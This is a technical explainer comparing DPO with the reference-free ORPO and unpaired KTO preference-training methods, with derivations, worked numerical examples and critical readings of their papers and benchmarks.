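# ORPO and KTO: preference training without a reference model or paired data, compared with DPO

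## Preference pairs, the reference model and DPO

Preference training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that it produces more of the responses people favour and fewer of those they dislike. People, or a second language model standing in for them, provide feedback by reading responses and recording their judgments. For some years, the standard way to use that feedback was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers trained a separate reward model to predict the judgments, then trained the language model to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one loss function, similar to an ordinary classification loss, could replace both steps.

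Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and a frozen copy of the starting model to measure changes against. A year after DPO was published, *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) dropped the frozen copy, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the pairs. Both requirements follow from a short piece of algebra, which also shows what a method has to replace if it drops one of them.

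### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it:

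π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. Multiplying dozens of token probabilities gives a tiny number, so researchers use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means a likelier response. A 50-token response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of roughly four in a billion billion. It averages −0.8 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.45. Each additional token adds another negative number, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities whatever their quality. DPO uses the sum without correcting for length.

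A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the probability of those responses, token by token, by minimising −log π(y|x). The model learns to imitate good responses, but the loss has no term for bad ones. SFT is the first phase of RLHF, and DPO also starts from the SFT model.

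### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen (y_w, for "winner") and one rejected (y_l, for "loser"). In the textbook procedure, the SFT model generates both responses and a human labeller picks the better one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But they also carry less information, because a pair records only which response was preferred, and both may be poor or both excellent.

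To learn from orderings one needs an assumption about where they come from. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is a logistic function of the difference:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

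Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists several ways in which real people can depart from this model, but both DPO and ordinary RLHF assume it. RLHF fits its reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs.

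### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

Once RLHF has a reward model, it looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. The factor β sets the price of parting.

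A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores for bad responses. The KL penalty limits this movement. It also preserves variety, since without it the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt (Raheja and Pochhi).

With the penalty in place, the best policy has a closed form, which researchers knew well before DPO:

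π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π_opt multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), which grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. The proof rearranges the objective for a given prompt into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The policy doesn't affect Z(x), so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_opt. β sets how strongly reward differences change the probabilities. Raising one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of e, about 2.7, takes 0.1 more reward at β = 0.1 and 1 more at β = 1.

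As a recipe this is hardly usable, because nobody can sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The logarithm of the ratio is the implicit reward: how much likelier a response has become, on a log scale, than it was under the reference model. The awkward Z(x) is still there. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtract one from the other and β log Z(x) drops out. Put the policy in training where π_opt stood, and the loss for one pair is

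L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the reward-model loss with β times the implicit reward in place of r, and training averages it over the dataset. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. The substitution also does not narrow the range of rewards the method can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

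DPO needs pairs because, with a single response, the unknown term β log Z(x) stays in the equation and takes too much computation to calculate. It needs a reference model because the KL penalty makes π_ref part of the optimal policy, from which the loss is derived. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of that model. But Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimum, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm, applies the penalty at every step. They think this explains why DPO overfits more easily.

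### A worked example

Suppose the chosen response to a prompt has 50 tokens, the rejected one has 40, and training with β = 0.1 is partly done.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 40 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, policy | −38 | −44 |
| Implicit reward | +2 | −6 |
| Implicit reward × β | +0.2 | −0.6 |

When training began, the policy was identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was −log 0.5 = 0.693. Now the scaled margin is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen response is 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371.

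In the same example, if β log Z(x) were 5, the full rewards would be 5.2 for the chosen response and 4.4 for the rejected one. If it were −5, they would be −4.8 and −5.6. The difference is 0.8 either way, but we couldn't tell from the chosen response alone whether its full reward was 5.2 or −4.8.

The reference model gave the rejected response the higher probability. DPO compares changes in probability, not the probabilities themselves. If training had moved the log-probability of the chosen response only to −39 and that of the rejected one to −38.5, the margin would be positive, at 0.15, but the policy would still be more likely to write the rejected response.

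### What the gradient does to each response

Write m for the scaled margin. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

Training steps against the gradient, so each update pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, both with weight β · σ(−m). Here σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong ordering under the current implicit rewards. In the example, it started at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the policy had moved the other way, to a margin of −0.8. Pairs that the policy still gets wrong therefore receive more weight than the rest.

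Rafailov and colleagues think this weighting matters a good deal. For comparison, they tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weighting. The resulting model, asked to summarize forum posts, repeated the word "when" over and over. They attribute this to the lack of any constraint on how far training lowers the probability of rejected text.

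The loss gives the two responses equal weight, but their probabilities need not change by the same factor. In the example, the chosen response has become about 7 times likelier and the rejected one about 400 times less likely, so most of the margin comes from making the rejected response less likely. The entire margin could come from this. If the policy's log-probabilities were −43 and −49, the implicit rewards would be −3 and −11. The margin would still be 0.8 and the loss 0.371, but the chosen response would be less likely than before training. The loss allows this outcome, which Raheja and Pochhi call likelihood displacement and list among the known failures of preference training.

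### DPO in use

In practice, DPO follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the SFT model that generated the pairs is available, it serves as the reference model. Often it isn't, because people reuse public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use it as the reference model, so that the reference model assigns reasonable probability to similar text. They set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

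The DPO paper's results explain why DPO became the standard for later methods to beat. On summarisation, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These margins are modest, and the models had at most 6 billion parameters. The stronger argument for DPO was that it achieved these results with almost no tuning and a much simpler training process than PPO.

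### The data and the tests

Comparisons between DPO and its rivals often use three datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two responses with a label for the one a human preferred. OpenAssistant, a smaller collection of conversations with human ratings, yields about 18,000 pairs. To build *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rather than people score every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Researchers convert these scores into pairs.

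Most of the tests also use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the model's response. Long answers can easily inflate this win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detail instead of brevity. Their length-controlled win rate estimates the result if both responses were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. With this correction, the same change of prompt raised the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

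Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. A judge model compares each response with a fixed baseline model's response. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers out of ten in short multi-turn conversations. MT-Bench is the least able of these benchmarks to distinguish between models. Across 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found that it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard, so a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench deserves little weight.

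GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) can be scored without a judge because their questions have right answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. BBH is a set of 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier language models scored below the average human rater.

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and models of the same family do much of the judging in the judged tests. If a method scores well on these tests after training on UltraFeedback, the score may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

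### Two departures

ORPO keeps the pairs but removes the reference model, which uses memory and computation. It also merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Without π_ref there is no implicit reward, so the derivation above no longer applies. ORPO instead compares the odds of the two responses under the policy alone, and the SFT part of its loss keeps the policy producing sensible text.

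KTO keeps the reference model and the implicit reward but trains on unpaired feedback: single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. DPO's pairwise loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's, which cancels Z(x). KTO's loss is pointwise, scoring each response separately, so Z(x) does not cancel this way, and KTO instead measures each implicit reward against a common reference point.

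## How ORPO adds an odds-ratio penalty to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good responses can also make bad responses more likely. Hong and colleagues saw this in a pilot study with OPT-350M, a small open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it only on the chosen responses from the HH-RLHF preference dataset and recorded the log-probability it gave the rejected ones at each batch. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up with a higher log-probability than the chosen ones. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a term to the SFT loss that is intended to prevent this.

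### Why SFT raises both responses

At each position, the SFT loss depends only on the probability of the chosen response's token. Because probabilities sum to 1, raising that token's probability lowers the total probability of the others, but nothing in the loss specifically targets the tokens that a rejected response would use. The chosen and rejected responses also have a lot in common, since both continue the same conversation, so a model that learns to write an assistant's replies will assign a higher probability to both.

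The rising probability of the rejected responses therefore does not indicate harm by itself, since a model pretrained on web text has to learn what an assistant's reply looks like. Preference training needs a gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and in the pilot study SFT did little to create one.

Hong and colleagues wanted to keep supervised fine-tuning's adaptation to the domain while penalising the rejected style. They based the penalty on unlikelihood training, which earlier researchers had used to reduce repetition in language models by penalising recently used tokens. Unlikelihood training requires someone to specify the unwanted tokens, whereas ORPO takes them from the rejected response in each pair, so the penalty is different for every prompt.

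### From token probabilities to the loss

ORPO begins by correcting for length. If a response has m tokens, its length-normalised likelihood P is given by

log P(y|x) = (1/m) · log π(y|x)

so P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Next comes the odds, the ratio of P to what is left over:

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

The odds are 0.11 at P = 0.1, 1 at P = 0.5 and 9 at P = 0.9. Dividing the odds of the chosen response by those of the rejected one gives the odds ratio, OR, and the preference term is

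L_OR = −log σ(log OR)

The log odds ratio is zero when the odds are equal, and the log-sigmoid turns it into a loss of the same shape as DPO's. Since σ(log OR) = OR / (1 + OR), this loss equals log(1 + 1/OR). It is 0.693 when the odds are equal and approaches zero as the odds ratio grows. If the two responses are identical, the odds ratio is 1 for any policy, and Hong and colleagues removed such pairs from their data.

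The full loss for one pair is

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

where L_SFT is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens, and so equal to −log P(y_w|x). The factor λ sets the weight of the preference term. No reference model appears anywhere in the formula, so training can start directly from a pretrained model.

### The worked example under ORPO

The responses from the DPO example, with the same log-probabilities under the policy, give these values:

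| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 50 | 40 |
| Log-probability, policy | −38 | −44 |
| Average per token | −0.76 | −1.10 |
| Length-normalised likelihood P | 0.468 | 0.333 |
| Odds | 0.879 | 0.499 |

The odds ratio is 0.879 / 0.499 = 1.76, and its logarithm is 0.566. Since σ(0.566) is 0.638, the odds-ratio loss is −log 0.638 = 0.450. The SFT loss is 0.76. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.450 = 0.805, and the odds-ratio term makes up about 6% of it.

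Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693 under DPO, but ORPO has no fixed starting loss. The reference log-probabilities in the DPO example were −40 for the chosen response and −38 for the rejected one. At those values the length-normalised likelihoods are 0.449 and 0.387, so the odds ratio is 1.29 and the odds-ratio loss is 0.573 before any training. Yet the model is about seven times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. The chosen response has the lower total log-probability only because it is longer, and length normalisation removes that effect. Neither loss therefore guarantees that the policy will write the chosen response more often than the rejected one.

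Without a reference model, ORPO relies on the SFT term to penalise a policy for becoming worse at writing good responses. In the example, DPO gave the same loss for log-probabilities of −43 and −49 as for −38 and −44, although in the first case the chosen response had become less likely than before training. The odds-ratio loss is also nearly the same, at 0.449 and 0.450. But the SFT loss is 0.86 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, so the ORPO totals are 0.905 and 0.805.

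### The gradient

To see what training does to each response, start with the logarithm of the odds, log P − log(1 − P). The gradient of log(1 − P) is −∇P / (1 − P), and since ∇P = P · ∇log P, the two parts combine neatly:

∇log odds = ∇log P · (1 + P / (1 − P)) = ∇log P / (1 − P)

The gradient of the odds-ratio loss follows from the chain rule:

∇L_OR = −δ · [ ∇log P(y_w|x) / (1 − P(y_w|x)) − ∇log P(y_l|x) / (1 − P(y_l|x)) ], with δ = 1 / (1 + OR)

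Hong and colleagues print this without the leading minus sign, but the loss they define requires one.

The factor δ gives more weight to pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, as σ(−m) does in DPO. Plain unlikelihood training lacks this weighting. δ equals σ(−log OR), which falls towards zero as the odds ratio grows. In the example it is 0.362, and it would be 0.638 if the two odds were swapped.

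Inside the brackets, each response has its own multiplier, 1/(1 − P), which is 1.88 for the chosen response and 1.50 for the rejected one. Multiplying these by δ and by λ = 0.1 gives weights of 0.068 and 0.054. The SFT term adds 1 to the chosen response's weight. Each step therefore raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a weight of 1.068 and lowers the rejected one's with a weight of 0.054, a ratio of about twenty to one, so ORPO at λ = 0.1 is still mostly supervised fine-tuning. DPO's gradient gives the two responses equal weight.

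### What the factor 1/(1 − P) does

The denominators amplify the gradient more when the likelihood of the response, P, is higher. They multiply it by 1.11 at P = 0.1 and by 10 at P = 0.9. In the March 2024 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues say instead that the amplification occurs when the likelihood is low, though their next sentence correctly describes faster adaptation to chosen responses as the likelihood increases.

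The gradient of the log-probability, ∇log P, does grow at low likelihood, because it equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, in an analysis of a different loss, that this makes each token's contribution inversely proportional to its likelihood, so a very unlikely token can dominate the update. This effect isn't specific to odds, since ∇log P also appears in the gradients of the SFT and DPO losses.

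The factor 1/(1 − P) keeps the odds-ratio term's push from weakening as a response becomes more likely. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and raising the score of a token with probability p by a small amount raises log p by (1 − p) times that amount. SFT therefore pushes hard on unlikely tokens and barely at all on tokens the model already predicts with near certainty. If, for simplicity, every token in a response has the same probability, so that p = P, dividing by 1 − P cancels the factor of 1 − p. The push is then 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1 at P = 0.1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 at P = 0.9, and only δ reduces it.

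Hong and colleagues report that Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, learned the domain and the preferences quickly from limited data under ORPO, and they say this agrees with their analysis of the gradient. But at the start of training, when likelihoods tend to be low, the factor is close to 1, so it can do little to speed up learning. With λ at 0.2, the value they used for that model, most of the push towards the chosen responses comes from the SFT term.

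### Odds ratio or probability ratio

The same loss could use a plain ratio of the two likelihoods, P(y_w|x) / P(y_l|x). In the example, this ratio is 1.40, its logarithm is 0.34 and the loss would be 0.538 instead of 0.450. Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because they expected the plain ratio to suppress the rejected responses too strongly.

The ORPO paper's argument starts from a simulation of 50,000 pairs of numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and treated as the likelihoods of two responses. The log odds ratios of these pairs spread much more widely than their log probability ratios. Calculated analytically, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio. The paper also plots the log probability ratio multiplied by β = 0.2, which reduces its standard deviation to 0.28.

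When the spread is narrow, the input to the log-sigmoid changes little as the likelihoods change, so training has to push the likelihoods further apart to reach the same loss. In the earlier example, with the chosen response held at P = 0.468, reducing the loss to 0.313 requires an input of 1. With the odds ratio, the rejected response's P has to fall from 0.333 to 0.244. With the probability ratio, it has to fall to 0.172, and with the probability ratio and β = 0.2, to 0.003. Rejected responses consist largely of ordinary words, so suppressing them that much may cause a model that has not yet adapted to the domain to lose the ability to write normal text.

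The reasoning is sound but mostly concerns scale. The most dramatic figure comes from β = 0.2, which Hong and colleagues included because earlier methods multiply their ratio by β. DPO, however, applies β to log-probabilities summed over the whole response, where differences are far larger. In the running example, the two implicit rewards differed by 8, while the per-token averages differed by 0.34. A developer could also multiply the per-token log ratio by a number greater than 1. At β = 1.8, its spread in the simulation would match that of the log odds ratio.

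Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, a study that breaks preference-training methods into their components, make the connection precise. Write Δ for the difference between the two average log-probabilities. When Δ is positive, they show,

L_OR ≤ −log σ( Δ / (1 − P(y_l|x)) )

and the two sides are nearly equal when Δ is small. In the example Δ is 0.34 and 1/(1 − P) for the rejected response is 1.50, so the right-hand side is 0.470, against the exact 0.450. The odds-ratio loss is therefore close to a loss on the plain log probability ratio, with a β that changes from pair to pair and is larger when the rejected response is likelier. Zhao and colleagues remark that researchers had not noticed this connection, and that several methods may contain the same components without anyone being aware of it.

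The odds ratio is gentler than the probability ratio only once the rejected response is unlikely enough. At the values in the example, the odds-ratio loss pushes the rejected response down with a weight of 0.54, before multiplication by λ, while the probability-ratio loss would use 0.42. If the chosen response stays at 0.468, the odds ratio pushes harder until the rejected response falls to about P = 0.23. Below that it pushes more gently, and in the limit its push is about half that of the probability ratio. The odds ratio also acts more strongly on whichever response is likelier, so once the chosen response is ahead, it raises that response more strongly than it lowers the rejected one, whereas the probability ratio treats the two equally. This supports the claim that odds put the chosen response first, but the effect is a factor of two or less at likelihoods like these.

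Hong and colleagues trained with both ratios on UltraFeedback, using the same hyperparameters, and tracked the log-probabilities. With the probability ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses soon fell below −4 on average per token, which means a typical token probability under 0.02. With the odds ratio, they fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. This result is consistent with the argument, but the experiment did not compare the quality of the text. Because both runs used the same hyperparameters, it also does not show how the probability ratio would perform with a scale chosen to suit it.

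### Why length normalisation matters here

If P were the probability of the whole response, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. The chosen response in the example has a log-probability of −38, so P is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and 1 − P rounds to exactly 1 in standard double precision. The odds, P/(1 − P), then equal P, and the log odds ratio is −38 − (−44) = 6, which is just the difference in log-probabilities. Even for a ten-token response with a typical token probability of 0.5, the odds are only about 0.1% greater than the probability.

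With length normalisation, P is typically large enough for the odds and the probability to differ noticeably. At P = 0.05 the odds exceed the probability by about 5%, and at P = 0.5 they are twice as large. The gap in the simulation therefore depends on how P is distributed. Drawing P uniformly between 0 and 1 produces many high values, where odds and probabilities differ most, but real pairs may not follow that distribution.

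Normalisation also makes ORPO's odds describe a typical token rather than the whole response. Hong and colleagues say that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to generate it. That would hold if the odds were calculated from the probability of the whole response. Applied to ORPO's odds for the chosen response in the example, it would mean that the model writes those exact 50 tokens nearly half the time, when the true probability is the tiny figure above.

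*LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning models, misstates ORPO's odds ratio as π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x), a plain ratio of response probabilities with neither odds nor length normalisation. With that formula, the example pair would have a log ratio of 6 and a loss of 0.002, compared with 0.450 under ORPO's own formula, so the preference term would have almost no effect on the pair.

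### How the weight λ changes training

In their main experiments, Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2, and 0.25 for Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, calls λ "beta", but it is unrelated to the β in DPO.

To see what λ does, they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values and followed the log-probabilities:

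| λ | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rise | Do not fall, and stay close to the chosen |
| 0.5 | Rise | Fall |
| 1.0 | Fall | Fall further, so the gap widens |

At λ = 0.1, the setting used for the ORPO paper's Mistral models, the loss falls mainly because the chosen responses become more likely. The rejected responses do not become less likely, even though the pilot study seemed to show that they needed to.

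The row for λ = 1.0 is more surprising, because the SFT term pushes the chosen responses up with full weight in every case. The example suggests how they can fall anyway. Suppose an update lowers the chosen response's log-probability from −38 to −39 and the rejected one's from −44 to −50, as might happen when the two share many words and suppressing one also suppresses the other. The SFT loss rises from 0.76 to 0.78, and the odds-ratio loss falls from 0.450 to 0.388. With λ = 0.1 the total loss rises from 0.805 to 0.819, but with λ = 1.0 it falls from 1.210 to 1.168. When λ is large, an update can therefore reduce the total loss while making the chosen response less likely, if the rejected response's likelihood drops by enough. This is the likelihood displacement seen with DPO, and the SFT term prevents it only while λ is small enough.

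How small λ must be to avoid lowering the log-probability of the chosen responses depends on the model and the data. With λ = 1.0, that log-probability fell on Mistral 7B. But when Hong and colleagues repeated their pilot study with the ORPO loss, training OPT-350M on HH-RLHF with the same λ, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose about as much as it had under SFT alone, while that of the rejected responses fell.

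Hong and colleagues also compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 1.0 on MT-Bench. The model with the larger weight did worse in extraction, math and reasoning, where questions usually have a definite answer, and better in STEM, humanities and roleplay, where they are more open. They think a wide margin makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the training set, which annotators like in open-ended text but which does not help with exact answers. This seems to conflict with the log-probabilities, since at λ = 1.0 the model gave the chosen responses less probability as training went on. A simpler explanation may be that a strong penalty on rejected responses damages some of what the model needs for exact answers. For instance, the rejected solution to a math problem may share most of its correct steps with the chosen one. The results are too weak to show which explanation is right, because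 MT-Bench separates models poorly even on its overall score, and these are differences between single categories at only two values of λ. Hong and colleagues conclude that a smaller λ is not always better and that the choice depends on the need and the model.

### Diversity of the responses

DPO's KL penalty helps preserve variety, and ORPO has no such penalty, so we would expect an ORPO model to vary its answers to a repeated prompt less. Hong and colleagues tested this by drawing five responses to each of 160 AlpacaEval prompts at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They used Google's Gemini-Pro to convert each response into a vector representing its content, then averaged the cosine similarity between vectors. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, so a higher average means less diversity.

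| | Responses to the same prompt | Responses to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8012 | 0.6019 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.8909 | 0.5173 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.8889 | 0.5658 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.9008 | 0.5091 |

The ORPO models gave more similar answers to the same prompt than the DPO models did. The difference was clear for Phi-2 and slight for Llama-2. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens, while DPO leaves a smoother distribution. But the ORPO models' answers differed more from one prompt to the next, which they take to mean that ORPO produces responses more specific to the instruction.

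Both readings are plausible and compatible, because a model that follows each instruction closely will give similar answers to one prompt and different answers to different prompts. But the second column could also reflect poor training, since a model that has learned little tends to produce vague or garbled text whatever the prompt, which raises the similarity across prompts. In the same paper, AlpacaEval could not evaluate the outputs of the Llama-2 model trained with SFT and then DPO, and Phi-2 gained little from DPO. If those are the models in the table, the difference may be due more to a failed DPO run than to ORPO.

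The training runs also differed in length. The DPO models had one epoch (one pass through the data) of SFT and up to three of DPO. ORPO ran for up to ten epochs, and Hong and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Longer training on the chosen responses could by itself make a model's answers to one prompt more alike. To attribute the loss of variety to the missing KL penalty, one would need to train the same model with and without that penalty, keeping everything else fixed.

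## What other reference-free objectives put in its place

DPO's loss takes only two numbers per pair from the reference model: the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, regroup the loss in a way that makes their role visible:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − γ_ref ), where γ_ref = β [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

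The bracket compares the two responses under the policy alone, and γ_ref is the baseline subtracted from the result. In the running example, with β = 0.1, the policy part is 0.1 × (−38 + 44) = 0.6. The reference model gave the chosen response a lower log-probability than the rejected one, −40 against −38, so γ_ref is 0.1 × (−40 + 38) = −0.2 and the margin is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the reference model had instead given the chosen response a log-probability 2 higher than the rejected one, the same policy would have a margin of only 0.4.

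The baseline also limits how far the policy drifts. The reference log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the size of each update, through the weight σ(−m), but not its direction. At β = 0.1, that weight drops from 0.5 to 0.05 once the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses has widened by 30. A method without a reference model needs another baseline and another way to keep the policy close to sensible text.

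### A uniform baseline and an SFT term

The simplest baseline comes from assuming a reference model that gives every response the same probability. Then γ_ref is zero and drops out. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which Xu and colleagues proposed for machine translation in 2024, adds an SFT term to what remains:

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − λ log π(y_w|x)

Here λ multiplies the SFT term, while in ORPO it multiplies the preference term. In the example, the preference term is −log σ(0.6) = 0.437, compared with 0.371 for DPO.

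The SFT term anchors the policy as it does in ORPO, but its strength depends heavily on whether the implementation sums or averages it over the response's tokens. The preference term raises the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 0.1 × σ(−0.6) = 0.035. With λ = 1, the SFT term's weight is 1 if summed, as written above, but only 0.02 if averaged over the 50 tokens. Summing makes CPO almost pure supervised fine-tuning, while averaging gives the two terms similar influence.

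The uniform baseline works badly when the two responses differ in length. For example, if a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, their total log-probabilities are −240 and −80. At β = 0.1, CPO's score difference is −16 and the pair gets a weight of almost 1. If the shorter response had been chosen instead, the difference would be +16 and the weight about one in nine million. CPO would therefore train almost entirely on pairs where the longer response was chosen. DPO would start both pairs at a weight of 0.5, because the reference model's log-probabilities contain the same length effect and subtracting them cancels it.

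Zhao and colleagues' measurements of response length fit this account. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch with each of several methods and recorded the average length of its AlpacaEval 2 answers. CPO produced the longest answers, averaging 2,155 characters, compared with 1,989 for DPO and 1,914 for ORPO, which normalises for length.

The SFT term can also hurt performance. When Zhao and colleagues added one to a length-normalised version of DPO, the length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama-3-70B. Their model already followed instructions and DPO's reference model still constrained it, so the SFT term had little to add. The test does not show what happens when the SFT term is the only constraint.

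### Length normalisation and a target margin

Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen also proposed in 2024, has neither a reference model nor an SFT term. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens. In the running example the averages are −0.76 and −1.10, so the difference is 0.34 before scaling and margin. Because averages are much smaller than sums, SimPO needs a larger β than DPO. At β = 2 and γ = 1, which Liao and colleagues used as fixed values when they varied one parameter at a time, the scaled difference is 0.68 and the margin brings it to −0.32. The loss is 0.866, whereas without the margin it would be 0.410.

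The margin increases the weight on pairs that the policy already orders correctly. With γ = 1 this pair has a weight of σ(0.32) = 0.58, and with γ = 0 it would have 0.34. The score difference reaches the target when the gap between the averages is γ/β, here 0.5. If the chosen response stayed at −0.76, the rejected one would have to fall to −1.26, a typical token probability of 0.28 instead of 0.33. The loss is still 0.693 at the target and keeps falling as the gap widens, so training can push the gap further.

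Liao and colleagues argue that γ is the parameter to tune because β only rescales the gradient and does not change where training settles. That can't be quite right, because β also appears inside the sigmoid and the target gap is γ/β, so doubling β halves the gap just as halving γ does.

### What a constant margin leaves out

SimPO's γ has the same position in the formula as DPO's γ_ref, but it is the same for every pair. Zhao and colleagues therefore interpret it as an implicit reference model that gives each chosen response a higher average log-probability than its rejected partner, always by the same amount. In support, they found that when they added a margin to DPO, which already has a reference model, its win rate fell steadily as the margin grew.

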